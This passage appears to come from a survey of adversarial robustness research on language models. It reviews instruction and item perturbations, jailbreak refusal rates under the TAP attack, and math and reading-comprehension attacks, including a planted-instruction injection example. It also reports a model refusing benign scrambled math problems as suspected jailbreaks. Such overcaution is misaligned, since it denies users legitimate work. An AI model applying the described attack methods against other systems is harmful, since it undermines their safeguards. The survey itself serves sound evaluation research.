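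Results varied greatly between instructions. The standard deviation is 0.36 for the 0.49 on mathematics and 0.32 for the 0.31 on SQuAD V2, so some altered instructions must have done little harm while others removed most of the accuracy. Adding three worked examples to the instruction made a larger and more consistent difference than the choice of task. Averaged over all attacks, the examples cut the drop rate from 0.33–0.39 to about 0.17 on mathematics, and from 0.16–0.20 to about 0.07 on SQuAD V2. The examples show the expected form of the answer, so the model presumably relies less on the instruction.

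### Which models lost most

| Model | Parameters | All datasets | Mathematics | SQuAD V2 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Vicuna-13B | 13 billion | 0.69 | no result | no result | 0.83 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 13 billion | 0.51 | no result | no result | 0.24 |
| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT | undisclosed | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
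| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Size doesn't explain this ranking, since the smallest model lost far less than the two with 13 billion parameters. Google had fine-tuned both Flan models on many tasks, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training, or memorised data, made them robust. Vicuna's result partly reflects how poorly it did without an attack. It scored 21% on SST-2, far below chance, so it must often have answered with something other than a label.

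The order of the tasks reverses for GPT-4, which lost almost nothing on mathematics but more than a quarter of its score on SQuAD V2. The standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.31 respectively, so the reversal could easily be due to which instructions happened to transfer.

GPT-4's low average is also weak evidence that it was more robust than ChatGPT, because the attacks were tuned against ChatGPT and then transferred to GPT-4. Other models also lost little accuracy to transferred attacks. When Zhu and colleagues gave the most damaging ChatGPT instructions to Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2, the drop rates averaged about 0.03 and 0.02 over the seven attacks, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4. Attacks may transfer more easily between two OpenAI models, but in this comparison GPT-4 had no advantage over Flan-T5-large, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

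A better-controlled test of model size compared three Llama2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, that Meta had fine-tuned in the same way. On SST-2 and CoLA, the larger models usually did better without an attack, but under attack a smaller model sometimes beat a larger one. PromptBench's website, the *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard*, is open to results for other models but lists only the original six.

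### Attacks on the questions themselves

AdvGLUE (2021) alters the classification items but not the instruction. It applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks and kept only the results that preserved the meaning. The attacks targeted BERT and similar models, which are small by current standards, so testing any later model on AdvGLUE measures its resistance to transfer attacks.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with both altered test items and altered instructions. Its average accuracy over the five tasks was 81% with clean items and 67% with AdvGLUE's. When they also altered the instruction with TextFooler, average accuracy fell to 11%, and accuracy on the sentiment task was 2%. Random guessing would get about half of a two-label task right, so a score near zero suggests that GPT-4 was reversing the labels or giving answers that the scoring program didn't recognise.

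PromptAttack avoids relying on transfer by having the target model write the altered items. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, gave each model an item with its correct label and asked for a new version that kept the meaning but would get a different label. They requested nine kinds of edit, such as changing two letters or paraphrasing the sentence. A filter discarded versions that strayed too far from the original. The attack counted as successful on an item if any of the nine versions changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The table shows success rates as a percentage of the items each model originally got right.

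| Task | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 23.8 | 48.7 | 37.0 |
| MNLI (inference) | 63.1 | 69.9 | 44.0 |
| RTE (inference, two labels) | 34.8 | 39.6 | 34.3 |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer this question?) | 45.6 | 78.4 | 40.4 |
| Average | 50.8 | 63.2 | 42.5 |

The average counts a second version of MNLI separately. Much of the success comes from allowing nine tries. Against GPT-3.5, no single kind of edit had an average success rate above 15%, and replacing up to two words with synonyms had a rate of only 3%. Word substitution was the strongest attack in *PromptRobust*, but there a search algorithm chose the words and the altered instruction applied to every item.

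The 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion one on every task. Each model wrote its own attack, so the larger one might have done worse because it wrote better attacks. To remove this difference, Xu and colleagues also gave both models the items that GPT-3.5 had written. These attacks succeeded 65% of the time on the smaller model and 74% on the larger. A larger model therefore isn't always harder to mislead, even within a family, though two models are too few to establish inverse scaling.

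### Successive versions of the same models

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) found in *Robustness Over Time* that neither upgrades nor larger sizes reliably made models more robust. They tested 33 versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and later extended the study to Qwen 3. They took altered instructions from *PromptRobust* and altered items from AdvGLUE, so all of the classification attacks were transfers.

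Altering the test items harmed the newer GPT models more than altering the instructions. For three versions of GPT-4o on SST-2, without worked examples, the drop rate was about 0.07 with altered instructions and about 0.30 with altered reviews. With worked examples, the altered instructions had almost no effect. *PromptRobust*'s focus on the instruction may therefore matter less for later models, though the instructions dated from 2023 and nobody had tuned them against GPT-4o. Later versions were also not always more robust. With altered instructions on SST-2, the drop rate was 0.004 for the first GPT-4 version in the study and 0.20 for the last.

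The evidence on Llama and Qwen is weaker, because many of their drop rates are negative, meaning that accuracy rose under attack. On RTE, the first-generation Llama models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters all have a drop rate of 0.000 for altered instructions and -0.246 for altered items. A model that gave every item the same label would produce this pattern, because changing the instruction wouldn't affect its answers, and its accuracy on AdvGLUE would differ only because that dataset has a different mix of right answers. All four versions of GPT-4 show a similar pattern on RTE when given worked examples, with drop rates of 0.000 and 0.197. The models were probably not doing the task in these cases, so the figures don't show that size failed to help.

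The study also tested jailbreaks, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Under TAP, an attack in which other models write and refine the jailbreak prompt, Llama 3 Instruct refused 68% of requests at 8 billion parameters and 47% at 70 billion. The paper concludes that larger Llama models are consistently less resistant, but its results for Llama 2 Chat don't support that. Under two of the three attacks, the 13-billion-parameter model refused more often than both the 7-billion and 70-billion models.

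Models that resist jailbreaks better can be less accurate at classification. Among three versions of GPT-3.5, the November 2023 version refused the most jailbreaks but scored only 19% on clean SST-2 items, compared with 87% and 74% for the other two. It often ignored the required answer format. To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate under TAP rose from 16% to 91%, while its SST-2 score fell from 84% to 52%. Safety training of this kind can evidently damage other abilities, although mixing in ordinary tasks might avoid much of the loss.

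### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open-weight models on reworded versions of well-known benchmarks. The main results cover six multiple-choice sets, including MMLU and a mathematics set. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful edit in each group of edits, averaged over the six sets. Padding means extra characters or blank lines around the prompt.

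| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These losses are modest compared with those in *PromptRobust*, but the edits were also milder because no algorithm searched for the most damaging ones. Larger models lost slightly less than smaller ones in the same family under typos and spacing changes. GPT-5 did no better than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, though it ran with minimal reasoning, which probably understates what it can do. Losses from padding showed no consistent trend with model size, as the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters lost more than twice as much as the one with 4 billion.

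Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let $p_i$ be the share of the differently worded versions of question $i$ that a model answers correctly. The total variance in correctness splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}_{\text{wording}}.$$

A question adds nothing to the variance due to wording if a model gets every version right or every version wrong, and it adds the maximum of 0.25 if the model gets half of them right. Wording accounted for up to half of the total variance for some models. Because each version was run only once, this share includes any randomness in the model's answers, so the true effect of wording is smaller.

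In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with up to 235 billion parameters. They had a Llama model replace words with synonyms throughout each item. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 7.7 points on average, while F1 on SQuAD fell by a little over 3. Rearranging sentences without changing the words lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1.6 points. As in *PromptRobust*, scores fell less on reading comprehension than on another task, and word substitution did more harm than rephrasing.

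Some of the loss on MMLU may come from rewording that made the questions harder. In one altered question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the right answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A person who had learned the theory might hesitate too. On SQuAD, the researchers did not allow changes to the answer, which could explain part of the difference between the tasks.

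Synonym substitutions appear to lower larger models' MMLU accuracy more, mostly because the smallest models started close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The last column below divides each model's loss by how far its accuracy was above 25%.

| Gemma 3 model | Clean accuracy | Loss in points | Drop rate | Loss as share of accuracy above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
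| 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The larger Gemma models look more fragile when measured by points lost or by drop rate, but size makes almost no difference after allowing for guessing. On SQuAD, the F1 loss from rearranged sentences shrinks with size, from 5.3 points at 1 billion parameters to 2.8 at 27 billion. Kostić and colleagues therefore conclude that the effect of size depends on the task.

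Ranked by the damage they do, changes to coding instructions follow a similar order to *PromptRobust*'s attacks. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025), a 2-billion-parameter coding model lost 24% of its performance under word-level changes to the task description, 12% under character-level changes and 5% under sentence-level changes. Heavier edits can do much more damage, particularly to the text of a mathematics problem. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94% to 48% at a 30% typo setting, with reasoning turned off.

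These losses cannot be ranked by size across studies because researchers keep writing their own versions of the same edits, and small differences between versions change the results. *perturber* (2026), a software service, defines 68 standard perturbations to address this problem.

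## Attacks on mathematical reasoning

A program can mark answers to math problems and recompute the correct answers when an experimenter changes the numbers. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) uses this method to test whether models can still solve problems they got right with other numbers.

In a solution with several steps, one early error can make the final answer wrong even if every later step is correct. For example, a model that calculates 4 × 24 as 80 and then divides by 16 will answer 5 instead of 6. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $q$, independently, and never corrects a mistake. It solves a problem of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. If an attack lowers $q$ from 0.98 to 0.95, accuracy falls from 96% to 90% on two-step problems, but from 85% to 66% on eight-step ones. Longer problems should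 therefore be easier to attack, unless the model corrects its mistakes.

Researchers have attacked mathematical reasoning by rewording problems, adding noise or irrelevant sentences, planting errors in partly finished solutions, and arguing for a wrong answer. *PromptRobust* altered the instruction but not the problems, and its word substitutions reduced models' accuracy on mathematics by nearly half.

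### Reworded problems

*MathAttack* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced words in math problems with near-synonyms. The program left names, numbers, times and places unchanged, because altering them could change the answer. It then hid each remaining word in turn to find the one the model's right answer depended on most, and tried synonyms for it. If none worked, it moved to the next most important word. The researchers checked every altered problem by hand and counted the attack as a failure if the problem's logic had changed.

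The table shows results on 307 GSM8K problems with at most three steps. Each ASR covers only the problems that the model first solved.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ASR | Clean accuracy, four worked examples | ASR, four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.8 billion | 18% | 88% | 22% | 53% |
| Flan-T5-xl | 3 billion | 21% | 83% | 32% | 45% |
| ChatGLM2 | 6 billion | 54% | 56% | 65% | 65% |
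| ChatGPT | undisclosed | 85% | 41% | 88% | 20% |

More accurate models were generally harder to attack, and worked examples lowered the ASR of every model except ChatGLM2. Trivial changes caused some failures. In a problem about the hobbies of 50 students, replacing "class" with "group" led ChatGPT to omit two hobbies from its equation and answer 40 instead of 25.

Altered problems transferred from stronger models to weaker ones but rarely in the other direction. Problems altered to mislead ChatGPT also misled Flan-T5-large 94% of the time and Flan-T5-xl 89% of the time, counting only problems these models could solve in their original form. Problems altered to mislead the two Flan-T5 models misled ChatGPT only 6% and 7% of the time. The samples may have been tiny, since the exact percentages are consistent with as few as 18 problems (17/18) and 16 problems (1/16). The Flan-T5 models were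 also so fragile that almost any rewording might have misled them. A control with randomly chosen synonyms would have shown how much the search contributed.

Zhou and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often on longer problems, on problems with more numbers, and on three-step problems than on two-step ones. The simple model of accumulating errors predicts this pattern, although none of the problems had more than three steps.

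*MSCR* (Sun, Dai and Ye, 2025) tested newer models by changing a single word in each problem. For each word, the attack collects possible replacements from the target model's representation of words, a dictionary of synonyms and a model that guesses missing words. It tries these one at a time until the target model gives a wrong answer and a second language model confirms the error. The table shows results for twelve open models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. Losses are in percentage points.

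| Model | GSM8K clean | Loss | Drop rate | MATH500 clean | Loss | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 94.4% | 18.8 | 0.20 | 93.0% | 13.8 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 93.7% | 25.6 | 0.27 | 92.8% | 14.2 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 83.1% | 25.6 | 0.31 | 81.2% | 18.0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 94.1% | 39.3 | 0.42 | 83.2% | 21.6 | 0.26 |
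| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 85.9% | 49.9 | 0.58 | 76.2% | 26.4 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 93.9% | 28.4 | 0.30 | 57.6% | 12.6 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 83.0% | 35.3 | 0.43 | 30.6% | 24.0 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 98.1% | 20.3 | 0.21 | 92.0% | 17.0 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 97.7% | 22.2 | 0.23 | 89.8% | 19.4 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 94.5% | 30.7 | 0.32 | 81.4% | 25.2 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 92.7% | 32.9 | 0.36 | 68.3% | 29.3 | 0.43 |
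| Gemma 2, 9B | 90.8% | 37.7 | 0.42 | 47.0% | 35.4 | 0.75 |

Within each family, larger models lost fewer points on both datasets, apart from a tie on GSM8K between the two smallest DeepSeek models. Nine of the twelve models had a lower drop rate on MATH500 than on GSM8K, even though MATH500 is harder, perhaps because its competition problems contain fewer ordinary words to replace.

These losses come from many attempts per problem, whereas clean accuracy comes from one attempt, averaged over three runs. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, and a model with a 1% chance of a random error on each attempt would have a 55% chance of failing at least once in 80 attempts, even if the replaced words made no difference. Smaller models make more random errors, so repeated attempts could also explain some of the size trend.

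Some replacements probably also changed the correct answer. Sun and colleagues took questions altered to attack Gemma 3 27B and gave them to two OpenAI models without running a new search. On GSM8K, o3 lost 15.9 points and GPT-4o lost 17.2, although the attack had succeeded against Gemma on only about 20% of the questions. If all of o3's extra errors were on those questions, it failed more than three-quarters of them, which would be surprising for a much stronger model doing school arithmetic. Changed answers would explain the errors better, since a search that stops at the first apparent error is more likely to select replacements that change the answer. On MATH500, o3 lost only 6.8 points.

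### Noise and irrelevant sentences

*ArithmAttack* (Abedin, Qamar and colleagues, 2025) inserted punctuation marks at random places in a problem without changing any words. The number of marks was 10%, 30% or 50% of the word count. Most robustness tests use a single intensity (*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, 2026), so they cannot show how quickly accuracy declines as an attack gets stronger. The table gives results on GSM8K, with the last two columns averaged over the three noise levels.

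| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 50% noise | Accuracy lost, as share of clean | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 82% | 77% | 4% | 13% |
| Mathstral, 7B | 78% | 71% | 7% | 20% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 75% | 72% | 3% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 74% | 67% | 4% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% | 49% | 14% | 32% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 50% | 36% | 21% | 42% |
| Mistral, 7B | 42% | 36% | 8% | 40% |
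| Zephyr, 7B | 23% | 10% | 34% | 75% |

The ASR is two to five times the share of accuracy lost, because many answers changed from wrong to right. At the lowest noise level, the DeepSeek model's accuracy didn't fall. Much of the ASR therefore probably reflects answers that any small change to the prompt could flip in either direction. The loss of accuracy is a better estimate of the punctuation's harm.

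Searching for a damaging edit matters far more than the amount of text changed. Llama 3 8B lost only 3 points on GSM8K when punctuation marks were scattered through each problem, one for every two words. In *MSCR*, the same model lost 35 points when one word was replaced.

Abedin and colleagues conclude that noise does more harm on harder problems, because attack success rates were higher on GSM8K than on the easier MultiArith for every model except Zephyr. The drops in accuracy suggest the opposite. At 50% noise, seven of the eight models lost more points on MultiArith than on GSM8K, including Llama 3.1, which lost 16 points on MultiArith and 5 on GSM8K.

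In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that would mislead a reasoning model on any problem. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to attack directly because they write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers therefore searched for additions that misled a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried them on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Their attack, CatAttack, misled V3 on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had first solved (35%), and R1 also gave wrong answers to 114 of these 574 altered problems (20%).

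The researchers then checked the results by hand. Only about 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1 made a real error on about 80% of those. Fewer than half of the automatically counted successes against R1 were therefore genuine, which adds to the doubts about attacks checked only by a model.

Rajeev and colleagues chose three additions from these results: general advice about saving money, a remark about how much cats sleep, and a question that suggests a possible numerical answer. They added each one to 225 problems from several sources. The error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% for R1 and from 2.8% to 8% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output.

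The higher rates count a problem as broken if any of the three additions led to an error. If 1.5% is R1's error rate on a single attempt, three independent attempts with no added text would produce at least one error on about 4.4% of the problems. The same calculation gives 8.3% for the Qwen model. The tripling of errors could therefore come entirely from the three attempts. If ordinary errors tend to recur on the same problems, the rates expected without the additions would be lower, and the additions could account for some of the increase.

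The separate results for each addition avoid this problem. R1's errors increased by a factor of 1.7 with the financial advice and 2.0 with the suggested number, but did not increase with the remark about cats. According to the paper's abstract, that remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. For the Qwen model, the factors were 1.9 with the financial advice and 1.2 with each of the other two additions. The numbers of errors are small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four.

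The additions also appeared to make reasoning longer. Responses grew to more than twice their original length on 16% of problems for R1, 33% for the Qwen model, 10% for OpenAI's o1 and 6% for o3-mini. Some responses would probably have doubled in length anyway, because reasoning models' response lengths vary between runs.

### Errors in partly finished solutions

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested what happens when an error is already present in the working. They gave 13 models a GSM8K problem with a partial solution and asked them to complete it, once with correct working and once with corrupted working. The five kinds of corruption were:

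- **Calculation error:** one equation has a wrong result.
- **Changed unit:** a quantity appears in a different unit, such as seconds instead of minutes.
- **False claim:** a correct equation stays in place, but an added sentence says that the problem's author believes a different result.
- **Skipped steps:** some of the working is missing, and the text goes straight to asking for the answer.
- **Extra text:** irrelevant facts surround correct working.

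The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Model | Parameters | Calculation error | Changed unit | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 | -2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 29 | 6 | 2 | 10 | -3 |
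| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 5 | 5 | -2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 25 | 20 | -2 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | undisclosed | -1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | -1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | -1 | 2 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
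| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **18** | **9** | **3** | **2** | **0.4** |

The effect of calculation errors is the most clearly related to model size. The two smallest models lost more than half of their accuracy, the two 8-billion-parameter models lost about a third, and the four models above 100 billion parameters lost between 3 and 8 points. Among those four, the losses show no further trend with size, and the paper marks none of them as statistically significant.

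Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to loss against the logarithm of model size. Each tenfold increase in size reduced the loss from calculation errors by 17 points, compared with 4 points for changed units, 3 for false claims and skipped steps, and almost nothing for extra text. They assumed that the five models of undisclosed size have either 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion parameters, which puts GPT-4o-mini among the largest. Without those five models, the reduction for calculation errors is about 21 points.

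The paper also concludes that changed units remain difficult at every scale, and that even the largest models lose 20% to 30% of their accuracy. But in its results, the four open models above 100 billion parameters lose only 1 to 7 points. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be correct, because many of the questions don't specify a unit. If the question is only how long something takes, an answer in seconds can be correct even though the answer key is in minutes.

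The published examples of padded working already contain the final answer, so a model only has to find and copy it. The small losses from extra text therefore don't show that the models are good at filtering out irrelevant facts.

When the supplied working contained a false equation, some models corrected it and others carried it forward. Gemini 3 Flash called one such error a typo and recomputed the value. In another problem, GPT-4o-mini accepted that 42 + 14 was 54, correctly halved it, and answered 27 instead of 28. Every model had the original question and could have started again, so the test partly measures whether a model checks the supplied working or takes it as an instruction to continue, and a model that can do the arithmetic can still fail.

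### Arguments for a wrong answer

In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) used much simpler mathematics, the addition of two numbers from 1 to 10. They had one language model write an argument for a wrong sum, inserted it between the problem and the request for an answer, and recorded whether a second model answered incorrectly. Some arguments imitated step-by-step working, while others drew on literature or philosophy.

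In one experiment, a large version of Google's PaLM 2 generated 1,000 attacks from each of four prompts, and these were tried on PaLM 2 models of several sizes. The charts show no clear overall trend, and larger models did not appear more robust. The most effective prompt varied with the size of the target. All of these models could presumably add single digits, so a lack of arithmetic skill can't explain the failures.

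Attacks usually succeeded more often when they argued for a larger error, although the relationship was noisy. A person, by contrast, would probably find it easier to reject 2 + 2 = 12 than 2 + 2 = 5. Getting a model to give a particular wrong sum was almost as easy as getting any wrong sum, so the arguments did more than confuse it. The prompt's format may have contributed, since it asserted a false result and then ended with an unfinished equation. Training to continue text could lead a model to complete the equation with the false result.

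Attacks written by GPT-4 were the most effective against every model tested, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. Training a PaLM 2 model on such attacks made it much more robust, even to most kinds of argument it had not seen in training. But one philosophical argument still worked as well as before, and too much of this training damaged the model's ability to copy simple strings of text.

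The nearest comparison with newer models is the false claims in *Fragile Thoughts*, which lowered accuracy by 17 points for Llama 3.1 8B but by no more than 4 for any model above 100 billion parameters or of undisclosed size. This suggests that large models have become harder to mislead with a false sum, but the test was easier to resist because it used a bare assertion instead of an argument and left the correct equation visible to the model. The section on reasoning models covers *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which inserted adversarial text into addition, multiplication and MATH problems while varying reasoning effort.

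### Newer models and harder problems

The best models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, and mild edits to its problems no longer reveal much about these models. Researchers have therefore moved to competition problems and stronger alterations. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 14 transformations to problems from AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition. The transformations include reversing the letters of each word, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, weaving two problems together and inserting pairs of negations that cancel out. Each prompt explained how to recover the original text.

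OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 7% of its accuracy on average, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10%. Among open models, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 55% and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the prompts for jailbreaks. Refusals count as failures in this study, although a jailbreak study would count them as successes for the model.

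These losses come partly from difficulty decoding the text, not only from weaknesses in mathematical reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% when a problem snaked across the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked down the columns, with identical mathematics. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts. Open models handled changes to words fairly well but often failed when a transformation broke words into separate characters. Responses also had a limit of 32,000 tokens, so a model that used many tokens on decoding might have run out before finishing the problem.

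Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last, to separate decoding from reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and every open model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely maintained their accuracy. Earlier working can therefore make later answers less accurate, even when it concerns an unrelated problem and contains no planted error.

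*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that solved a problem will still solve changed versions of it. The team wrote programs that generate new versions of olympiad problems with different numbers, and reports that these can systematically mislead Qwen models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. New numbers usually change the right answer, so the new versions test whether a model has a reliable method for that type of problem.

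*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) used the competition's data to examine which changes lowered a model's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points on a problem it had always solved. Across eight systems, adding a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem did so in 43% of cases, while surface edits such as typos and rephrasing did so in 10% or fewer. The estimates rest on only seven olympiad problems, but they suggest that strong models now have more trouble checking whether a problem makes sense than handling changes to its wording.

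A larger test on two small reasoning models supports this. Ishraq and colleagues used 164 problems from another American competition, each with an added contradiction that people had verified. The correct answer was that no solution existed. None of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's 274 responses pointed out the contradiction, and 44% gave the original problem's answer. Qwen3.5-4B reached its 16,000-token limit without a conclusion in 79% of its responses.

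Difficulty alone doesn't predict where a model will fail. In the competition's data, Ishraq and colleagues found that models were more robust on easier olympiad problems but less robust on easier MATH problems. The reversal may come from the choice of edits, since one damaging kind of rewrite appeared on 88% of the easiest MATH problems and only 45% of the hardest. Among the 39 MATH problems without that rewrite, models were again more robust on the easier ones, though the researchers chose this subset after seeing the reversal.

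## Misleading text in reading comprehension and question answering

In reading comprehension, a model has to take its answer from text supplied with the question, so anyone who controls part of that text controls part of the evidence. The model often cannot check a false statement in the passage unless it already knows the subject, whereas it can check a sum by redoing it. Assistants that answer questions from web pages have the same problem.

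An attacker could add one sentence to the end of the SQuAD passage on precipitation, where the right answer is "gravity", and the choice of sentence would determine what is tested. "Buoyancy causes bubbles to rise" tests whether the model can tell a relevant sentence from one that only resembles the question. "Magnetism causes precipitation to fall" contradicts the rest of the passage and tests how the model handles conflicting evidence. An instruction to print "umbrella" tests whether the model keeps to the user's task. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) makes a similar distinction between poisoning, which changes the answer to a question, and injection, which changes the task.

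A study's success rate depends on which of these effects it counts. Suppose that the attacker's text both blames magnetism and tells the model to end its response with "umbrella", and that a model which always answered "gravity" before the attack now gives these 100 responses:

| Response | Number | Wrong answer | Attacker's answer | Instruction obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gravity | 50 | no | no | no |
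| temperature | 10 | yes | no | no |
| magnetism | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| gravity, umbrella | 20 | no | no | yes |
| magnetism, umbrella | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Success rate | | 30% | 20% | 25% |

The attack affected half of the responses, but none of the three success rates is above 30%. The score for the response "gravity, umbrella" also depends on the scoring rule. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) instructs a judge model to count a response as a success for the attacker if it obeys the planted instruction, even if it also partly answers the user. Exact matching against the answer key would mark "gravity, umbrella" wrong, and F1 would give it 0.67.

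### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. Their program first changed the question to ask about something else. For example, a question about the ABC division that handles domestic television distribution became one about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then chose a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the right one ("Central Park") and combined it with the changed question to form a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

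The main attack tried up to five approved sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. A weaker version added one randomly chosen approved sentence. The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 questions. The 46.6 is an average of the published results for the 16 systems.

| | No added sentence | Random sentence | Most damaging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
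| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

About a quarter of the systems' total loss came from choosing the most damaging sentence. People lost 13 points under the same rule, but mostly through ordinary mistakes, since answering five versions of a question gives five chances for error. When people failed a question they had first answered correctly, they took their answer from the added sentence 27% of the time, compared with 97% for the four systems that Jia and Liang examined closely.

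Most perturbation attacks exploit oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer even though the meaning hasn't changed. Distracting sentences exploit what Jia and Liang call overstability, where a model treats two sentences alike even though their meanings differ. The systems they tested could often find the answer by matching words, and the added sentence shared many words with the question. Short questions were harder to attack, perhaps because changing one word removed much of the overlap.

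Training on such sentences gave little general protection. It raised one system's F1 under the main attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when the researchers used different fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the passage, the retrained system scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

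These systems were small programs trained to select a stretch of text from a passage, so their drops in performance don't predict how a modern chatbot would do. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes how later researchers made the distractors more varied and how SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions. The phrases appended in *PromptRobust* barely affected performance on SQuAD 2.0, but they were added to the instruction, not the passage.

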